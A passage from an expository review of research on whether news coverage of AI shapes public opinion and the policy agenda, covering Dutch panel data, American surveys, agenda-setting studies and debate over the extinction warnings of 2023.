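| Outlets describe a larger effect on society | No trend on either measure |
| People expect a larger effect | No. The models show a slight decline |
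| Exposure to articles describing a larger effect makes people expect one | No detectable effect |
| Coverage becomes more negative | No trend in tone, and the share of negative sentences fell |
| People expect a worse effect | No. The models show slightly more positive views |
| Exposure to negative articles makes people expect a worse effect | No detectable effect |

Exposure had a substantial effect on awareness. Among people who had not yet heard of ChatGPT, the model predicts that 45% of those with fairly low exposure would hear of it by the next wave, compared with 54% of those with fairly high exposure. The awareness figures are probably a little high, because answering a question about ChatGPT makes a person aware of it. The researchers also removed people who said they knew of it in one wave but not in a later one.

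For negative coverage, the estimated effect on opinion was −0.01 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.04, so the data are compatible with effects from about −0.09 to +0.07. Even at the bottom of that range, the opinion of someone with unusually high exposure to negative articles would fall by only about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. A large effect is unlikely unless the exposure scores are inaccurate.

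### A dip in the spring of 2023

The models miss a short-lived change that is visible in the average answers for each wave.

| Average answer, 1–7 | Jan–Feb | Mar–Apr | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect on society (7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Direction of the effect (7 = better) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

Between the first two of these waves, people came to expect a larger and worse effect. By the summer, most of the added pessimism had gone. Because the models use each person's previous answer, the earliest opinions they explain are from March and April, when views were most negative. A trend measured from that point was likely to look positive.

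Some of the drop could come from people who had only just heard of ChatGPT. But if everyone else's average had stayed the same, they would have had to average about 2.5 to account for the whole drop, which seems too low.

The timing fits the panic hypothesis, since the open letter calling for a pause in AI development appeared in March 2023. But Dubèl and colleagues found no sign that readers of more negative outlets changed their minds more than other people did. The warnings may have reached everyone about equally, or people may have been reacting to something else, such as students handing in essays written by a chatbot. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

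### What could hide an effect

The exposure scores are rough. Dubèl and colleagues asked how often people used an outlet, not which articles they read, and relied on answers from the first wave throughout. The average outlet published only about 12 articles mentioning ChatGPT a month, so a daily reader could easily have missed most of them. Random error of this kind usually shrinks an estimate:

estimated effect ≈ true effect × reliability of the exposure score

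If the reliability were 0.4, a true effect of 0.10 standard deviations would appear as 0.04, which this study could not have distinguished from zero. The awareness result is some evidence that the scores capture real exposure, but it supports only the article counts, and the tone measure could still be wrong. For example, a sentence reporting that ChatGPT easily passed a law exam is positive about ChatGPT but may worry a law student.

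Similar coverage across outlets would also hide an effect. If every newspaper reported the same warning on the same day and all readers became half a point gloomier, comparing one paper's readers with another's would show no difference. The change would appear only in the overall average, where other influences could offset it. The researchers also didn't code television or social media, so their analysis would miss any effect of those.

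The study also began late. When respondents were first asked about ChatGPT, 56% had already heard of it, and many had probably formed an opinion. Ryazanov and colleagues found an increase in danger language on English-language sites by comparing articles from before and after ChatGPT's launch, but that comparison isn't possible with a corpus that starts in January 2023. Dubèl and colleagues also note that because they found no lasting panic in the Netherlands, they could not test whether the media drive one when it happens.

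Kim and Jung (2025) also found a gap between news and opinion when they compared South Korean news articles about generative AI with public comments from early 2023 to mid-2024. The news amplified the risks, but the public discussed them differently, and the media's influence stayed mostly within particular channels. People who post comments are not a random sample of the public, so this is weaker evidence than a survey, but it covers a longer period and a different media system.

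### Surveys that find a connection

Several American surveys have found that people's news use is related to their views of AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,936 adults in March 2020 and reached 1,205 of them again that fall. Among people who had given similar answers in March, those who followed technology news nearly every day were about 0.3 points more supportive of AI in the fall, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those who rarely followed it. The researchers also examined 114 news stories from the same months and found that 55% presented AI as social progress and 33% as a Pandora's box. They concluded that mostly favorable coverage had made its audience more supportive of AI.

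Interviewing the same people twice makes this stronger evidence than a one-time survey. But Brewer and colleagues asked about technology news in general, and people who follow it daily may have warmed to AI for other reasons, such as working in the industry. The respondents' first thoughts about AI also didn't match the balance of the coverage, since 13% mentioned a danger and only 9% mentioned progress. Heavier users of technology news were more likely to mention each, perhaps because they had more to say about AI in general. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, when most respondents had no chatbot to try.

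*The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* (Yan, Morrow and colleagues, 2025) also links news use to worry about AI. In August 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, the researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults and found that 83% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might spread misinformation during the 2024 presidential election. Each step up a seven-step scale of how often people came across AI news was associated with 28% higher odds of concern, equivalent to going from an 80% chance of being concerned to about 84%. Television was the only news source with a clear link of its own to concern. Using tools such as ChatGPT was not significantly linked to concern.

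Television viewers in the sample were older, and the connection was especially strong among people aged 65 and over. Yan and colleagues therefore warn that the connection may reflect differences between generations rather than the influence of television. They also counted people who answered "don't know" as unconcerned, and these people made up about two fifths of the unconcerned group. So the result may be partly due to people who follow the news being more likely to have an opinion, which would fit the Dutch finding on awareness.

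These two surveys don't contradict each other, since someone can support the development of AI and still worry about fake election videos. *How the Public Makes Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Lee and colleagues, also links more exposure to AI information in the media with stronger support, based on a survey of 1,206 American adults. The link was stronger among people who felt more anger and less hope about AI. *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”* (Li, Zheng and Xu, 2025) compared four explanations for the opinions of 981 Americans. Media use ranked third, behind trust and ways of coping with a perceived threat from AI, and ahead of knowledge.

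*In AI We Trust*, a 2023 article based on a nationally representative American survey, found that the relation between people's media diets and their trust in those who manage AI differed between liberals and conservatives. If more news went with higher trust in one group and lower trust in the other, a single estimate for all readers, like the one in the Dutch study, could be close to zero and hide both effects.

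Most of these surveys asked only about news, though people also learn about AI from films. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines news and entertainment together. It draws on cultivation theory, which holds that heavy media users gradually come to see the world as the media portray it. The theory distinguishes beliefs about facts, such as how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, from broader attitudes, such as whether to fear it. A study that measured only attitudes could miss people who had become convinced that AGI was close but felt no differently about it.

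A correlation from a one-time survey doesn't show whether news use affects people's views of AI or the reverse. Frightening television reports may worry viewers, or worried viewers may look for more reports. Something else may also cause both. For example, a translator who sees a chatbot do the same job has reason to worry about AI and to read about it. Controlling for age or education removes only the differences that researchers measured. Interviewing the same people again helps establish which came first, but people who choose different news may also have different experiences between interviews. Random assignment removes these problems. In experiments, news texts have produced small changes in views of AI, so the correlations could partly reflect the influence of news.

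### American opinion in 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed about 1,300 American adults twice in 2026, and 1,241 people answered both times. The figures below come from the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| | February 17 – March 20 | June 16 – July 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's impact on the US over ten years to be negative | 42% | 39% |
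| Expect it to be positive | 17% | 18% |
| Think the government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% | 61% |
| Used AI almost every day in the past month | 22% | 16% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 16% | 21% |

Of the changes in opinion that the Annenberg Public Policy Center tested, only those on data centers were larger than chance would readily explain. Views also varied greatly by subject. In the summer survey, 58% expected AI to harm employment and 12% expected it to help. In the spring survey, 57% expected it to benefit medical research, and 29%, or about two fifths of those who were working, worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

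These results don't closely follow the tone of the news. By CARMA's count, coverage was less optimistic in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, but people's general outlook stayed about the same between the two surveys. This suggests that overall tone may not quickly change that outlook, though coverage could have become less optimistic before February and changed opinion by then. The share of people who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was also nearly unchanged, at 78% in the spring and 76% in the summer.

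Opposition to data centers rose by 12 percentage points in four months. People might have learned about the centers from the news, a construction plan in their town, a higher electricity bill or a neighbor with a petition. An overall tone score can't separate these influences. To test the influence of news, researchers would need monthly counts of data center stories in each area and the dates of local proposals.

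Personal use is another possible cause of people's views. In the summer survey, 29% of frequent users expected AI to have a positive impact on the country and 29% a negative one. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9% expected a positive impact and 54% a negative one. This fits Grady and Castro's claim that familiarity reduces fear, but people who dislike AI may avoid using it. The positive share among frequent users rose from 23% in the spring, while the group shrank from 38% of adults to 34%. Less enthusiastic users may have left the group without anyone changing their mind.

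More than three years after Grady and Castro described a rising panic, about two thirds of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That is hard to reconcile with a brief scare, but their cycle has no timetable, so almost any delay would fit it. The harms people expect may also be real, which would make lasting concern reasonable.

Both Annenberg surveys took place before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 and the heavy coverage of extinction that followed, so they provide a baseline. If the center interviewed the same people again and asked which outlets they had used that month, it could check whether those who saw the most coverage changed their views the most.

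## Evidence on whether coverage shapes the policy agenda

Governments could respond to AI news even if, as in the Dutch survey, it barely changes what people think of the technology. A minister who often sees front-page stories about extinction may assume that voters are worried, or may start to worry too. News can therefore affect the policy agenda, the issues that politicians take up, either by changing public opinion, which politicians follow, or by influencing politicians directly. Influence can also run the other way, when reporters cover hearings held by politicians and warnings issued by companies. In all three cases AI news and political activity rise together, so a correlation between them doesn't show what caused it.

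### When politicians respond to the news

Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, compared 19 studies of periods outside election campaigns. About eight found that the media strongly affected the political agenda, four found a considerable effect, three a weak one and four hardly any. The results differ partly because researchers measured different things as the agenda. Walgrave and Van Aelst distinguish a symbolic agenda of speeches, debates and press releases from a substantial one of laws, budgets and administrative measures. Every study that found a strong effect measured the symbolic agenda. This is unsurprising, since presidents make many of their public remarks to get into the news.

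They also suggest that politicians are more likely to react to news coverage when an issue is new, when people can't observe it for themselves, when the coverage is negative and points to a clear solution, and when one institution is plainly responsible. A reaction is also more likely when all the major outlets cover the issue in the same way for some time. AI met several of these conditions in 2023, but there was no agreed solution, and responsibility was spread across many committees, agencies and countries. Bruinsma and colleagues describe the Swedish parliament as relatively silent on AI while the European Union took the lead on regulation.

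Walgrave and Van Aelst expect politicians' quick reactions to be mostly symbolic, because laws take time. Senator Ted Cruz's remark "scary as hell", made within about two days of Jacob Coxon's resignation, was one example. The EU's AI Act was slow and substantial, but the European Commission proposed it in 2021, so news coverage in 2023 can't explain why it began.

Walgrave and Van Aelst argue that politicians follow the news mainly because they treat it as a sign of what the public wants. If legislators believe that a week of frightening headlines has frightened voters, they may act on that belief even if they are wrong. A survey that finds no change in opinion, like the Dutch one, therefore can't rule out an effect on policy.

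News can also lead people to speak up about an issue without changing their opinions. *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) showed that exposure to news causes Americans to take public stands on issues and join national policy conversations more often. The finding isn't about AI, but a legislator whose constituents start writing about AI may not consider whether their opinions are new.

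### When the news follows policy

Reporters attend press conferences and publish polls, so coverage ought to reflect both policy and public opinion. *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News* (Wlezien and Soroka, 2023) tested this with US spending on defense, welfare and health from 1980 to 2018. The researchers used a program to count sentences about spending increases and cuts in 17 newspapers, then subtracted the second count from the first. They compared the result with budget decisions and with survey data on whether Americans think the government spends too much or too little.

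The survey takes place around March and Congress usually settles the budget in the fall, which helps separate cause from effect. Coverage in the first half of a fiscal year followed what the public had wanted the year before. Coverage in the second half followed that year's budget decisions, though this link was only marginally significant. Early coverage also predicted spending decisions about as well as public opinion did, with standardized effects of 0.23 and 0.24, respectively. But the effects of coverage disappeared when Wlezien and Soroka used more recent coverage in their models. The evidence that coverage follows opinion and policy held up better, and they conclude that the media mostly reflect both.

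News may influence policy more on AI than on defense and welfare. Politicians have settled views on those older issues, and Walgrave and Van Aelst expect news to have more influence on new ones. The order of events is also harder to establish for AI, which has no annual budget vote or long-running March survey. Still, Xian and co-authors, whose work Bruinsma and colleagues summarize, found that English-language news on generative AI spiked at the time of technical breakthroughs and policy debates. Articles on regulation and security followed that pattern closely, as they would if reporters were covering what governments did.

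Companies help to make the political events that reporters cover. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. In Leach's account, they told stories about what AI had done and would do, and used them to argue for some kinds of regulation and to present others as unworkable or even anti-American. The study didn't compare the hearings with news coverage, so it can't show how much of this testimony reached readers. But an article that quotes a hearing may relay a company's own position, and a content analysis would count it simply as news about regulation.

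### Stories sent to state legislators

The only experiment on lawmakers and AI stories took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's launch. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators, sending each one of six versions at random (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some emails told a story, such as police wrongly arresting Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. The control emails only described the organization and linked to its website. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar that December.

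The researchers recorded whether recipients clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. The full paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that engagement was 34% higher with stories than with the control emails, and 28% higher with expert information. These are relative increases, so if 10% of legislators had responded to the control email, 13.4% would have responded to a story and 12.8% to expert information. It surprised the researchers that stories did about as well as expert information, given how much people in AI policy value expertise.

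Emails about ethics and emails about economic competition were also equally effective, regardless of the legislator's party. This fits *How new issues become polarized*, which surveyed 129 state legislators and describes early AI policymaking in the United States as apparently bipartisan. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more to the emails, as did those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures that most need information are often the hardest to reach.

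The experiment tested emails to legislators, not news coverage. A legislator who opens an email knows that it came from an organization with a purpose, and has no reason to think that voters have read it too. A front-page story also reaches colleagues, rivals and constituents, so it could have a larger effect. But clicking a link takes little effort and doesn't commit a legislator to supporting a bill. Part of the difference in clicks may also arise because a story or a fact sheet gives people more to click on than a link to an organization's home page.

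The results show that a concrete present harm could get a legislator's attention before the surge in AI news. None of the messages concerned extinction, so the results can't show whether warnings about it would compete with a story like Williams's.

### Weekly counts from 2017 to 2019

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) comes closest to testing whether the news or politicians moved first on AI. For each week from January 2017 to December 2019, Schiff counted *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence (5,773 in total), tweets about AI by members of Congress (1,477), and tweets from anyone who used the hashtag #AI (4.9 million). The table shows how much one count rose in weeks when another was one standard deviation higher.

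| Count that was higher | Count that rose in the same week | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| *Times* articles | Congress's tweets | 13.1% |
| Congress's tweets | *Times* articles | 8.5% |
| Public tweets | Congress's tweets | 22.4% |
| Congress's tweets | Public tweets | 2.4% |
| *Times* articles | Public tweets | No detectable change |
| Public tweets | *Times* articles | No detectable change |

The 13.1% amounts to less than one extra tweet a week from all of Congress. It may also be too high, because the paper's totals imply larger weekly averages than the baselines it uses. With those larger averages, the figures would be about 9% for the *Times* and 4% for Congress.

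The news and Congress each predicted the other within the same week, so the table can't show which moved first. Schiff also ran a model that includes all three groups and uses data from the two previous weeks. In that model, public tweets still predicted what Congress tweeted, but the effect of *Times* articles was borderline and could have been zero.

The results don't support the idea that news shaped the policy agenda by influencing the public, since *Times* articles didn't detectably affect public tweets. But those tweets came from people who used the hashtag #AI, who surely differ from most voters. Schiff thinks they also differ from the academics and campaigners who focus on AI ethics. Their influence on Congress was clear only for AI in general and for its economic side.

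When news coverage of an issue and congressional attention to it both rise, that is weak evidence that the coverage influenced Congress, as the example of ethics shows. The share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned ethical issues rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, and the share of *Times* articles that did so rose from about 70% to over 90%. But Schiff found no statistically significant link between the two on ethics from week to week.

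These are also tweets, which belong to the symbolic agenda, where media effects are easiest to find. Köstler and Ossewaarde (2022) examined German news alongside parliamentary documents, which are more formal records. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, reports that this material described AI as a driver of national development, with some tension over inclusion and accountability. Themes shared by the news and parliamentary documents don't show which influenced the other. No published study appears to have established whether AI news since ChatGPT's launch came before or after bills, hearings or parliamentary speeches.

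Even when news coverage clearly rises before policy activity, the order might mislead researchers about which caused the other. Suppose a committee announces a hearing on AI for the following week. Newspapers publish 30 articles previewing it and 10 more after it. A researcher comparing weekly counts of articles and hearings would see coverage rise first and could conclude that it led to the hearing, although the hearing caused all 40 articles.

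### The spring of 2023

The same difficulty affects the best-known episode, in which warnings about AI and political activity both increased within a few months.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 14 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| March 22 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a pause |
| Early May | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google and warns about AI |
| May 16 | Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testifies to a US Senate subcommittee |
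| May 30 | The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes a statement on extinction signed by researchers and heads of AI companies |
| September | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeats the statement's wording |
| End of October | US President Joe Biden issues an executive order on AI |
| November | Britain hosts an international summit on AI safety |

News of the letter may have alarmed the public, and politicians may have responded to that alarm. A brief dip in Dutch opinion that spring offers some support for this explanation, but most of the dip had passed by the summer, before von der Leyen's speech and the British summit. If public alarm led to those events, politicians were probably responding to alarm they assumed still existed, or to the public in other countries.

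Politicians could also have reacted to the coverage without waiting for voters. The Senate hearing came 55 days after the letter, and a hearing is the kind of quick, mostly symbolic response that Walgrave and Van Aelst expect. An executive order and a summit take longer to prepare, which is also consistent with their account.

The third reading is based on the fact that journalists caused none of the events in the table. A company released a product, two nonprofits published texts, a scientist resigned, and politicians held a hearing and a summit, all of which reporters then covered. One of the danger headlines in Roe and Perkins' British sample came from Altman's testimony, so a count of alarming headlines from that May partly measures what politicians were already doing. Leaders also appeared more in AI news after ChatGPT's launch, which fits this reading.

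All three can be true at once. *Media, political agendas and public policy* (Van Aelst, 2014) argues that the media link politicians, the public and other groups and let them respond to one another on a few main issues. Coverage of the letter could have encouraged senators to call Altman, whose testimony then generated more coverage. Legislators, their staff and their children could also try ChatGPT themselves, so some of the political response might have come even with far less coverage.

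### Whether talk of extinction distracted lawmakers

If warnings did influence politicians, they may have drawn attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent distraction among ordinary readers, but a legislature has limited time for hearings and drafting, so the argument is stronger there. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, goes further and argues that the distraction served the companies. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organization that monitors automated decision-making, and published the article in April 2026. His argument has four steps:

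1. Until 2023, policymakers who discussed the risks of AI meant documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes.
2. Rules against those problems, especially the AI Act, threatened the companies' profits.
3. Executives then began to warn of extinction, which made present risks look small and suggested that only the makers of AI could control it.
4. Politicians adopted this language and became gentler with the industry.

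He contrasts this with the tobacco companies, whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI companies, he writes, moved the discussion to future harms. For the first step, he cites a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021, neither of which lists the collapse of society among AI's risks. For the last step, he notes that in September 2023 von der Leyen praised voluntary rules designed by the industry seconds after she mentioned extinction. Some months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

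The language did change, and politicians seem to have taken it from the warnings, since von der Leyen repeated the May statement's words. The evidence about AI executives' motives is much weaker. Kayser-Bril points out that executives who signed the March letter didn't pause their own work, but a sincere signer might also have carried on, because a company that stopped alone would have fallen behind its rivals. He also observes that even the nuclear industry never advertised the danger of its product. That could mean AI executives found a cleverer strategy, or that some of them believed what they were saying. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked than that they secretly agreed to tell it.

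His account also overstates the companies' role. He describes the May statement as the work of the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a nonprofit published it, and its signatories included academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Hinton, who had left Google that month. The industry may still have benefited, since a sincere warning from outsiders can help the companies.

The record of 2023 gives little sign that lawmakers neglected present harms. Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. In the month of the order, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased AI, had warned that playing down existing harms shifts "legislative attention", yet she called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, election interference and deepfakes. Of the six Senate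 hearings that Leach studied, one was about journalism and another about election deepfakes.

Interest in present harms also persisted outside government. Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and copyright were more frequent after the warnings than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the pause letter, though searches for autonomous weapons fell. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $0.57 million in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. Searches and grants are poor measures of what lawmakers think, but they are evidence against a general collapse in concern about present harms.

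The British summit is the best evidence on the other side. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said other national and international processes were better suited to bias, misinformation and job losses. This division is reasonable because a danger to everyone needs international agreement more than a biased hiring program does. But it avoids drawing attention away from those other problems only if ministers put as much effort into the other processes, and a summit with heads of government and companies attracts more effort than most.

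Neither side can show what would have happened without the warnings. Suppose members of Congress introduced three bills on present harms in one year and seven in the next, after the warnings began. If ChatGPT alone would have led them to introduce 12, the warnings prevented five bills even though attention rose, and a count of actual bills would not show this. One could just as reasonably suppose that they would have introduced only four without the warnings. Introducing a bill is also largely symbolic unless it passes, so the 2023 record is better evidence of what lawmakers discussed than of what they did.

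The AI Act is a better test because it was a substantial measure that companies wanted to change. The European Parliament passed it in March 2024, with rules that depend on how risky a use of AI is. Extinction talk therefore didn't stop Europe from regulating present uses, though it may have helped to weaken the rules. Kayser-Bril's only evidence that it did is the order of events, and companies lobby against costly rules whether or not anyone is discussing extinction. The warnings have also changed since the period he describes. Coxon's warning in September 2026 accused the companies themselves, which gave lawmakers a reason to restrict them rather than trust them.
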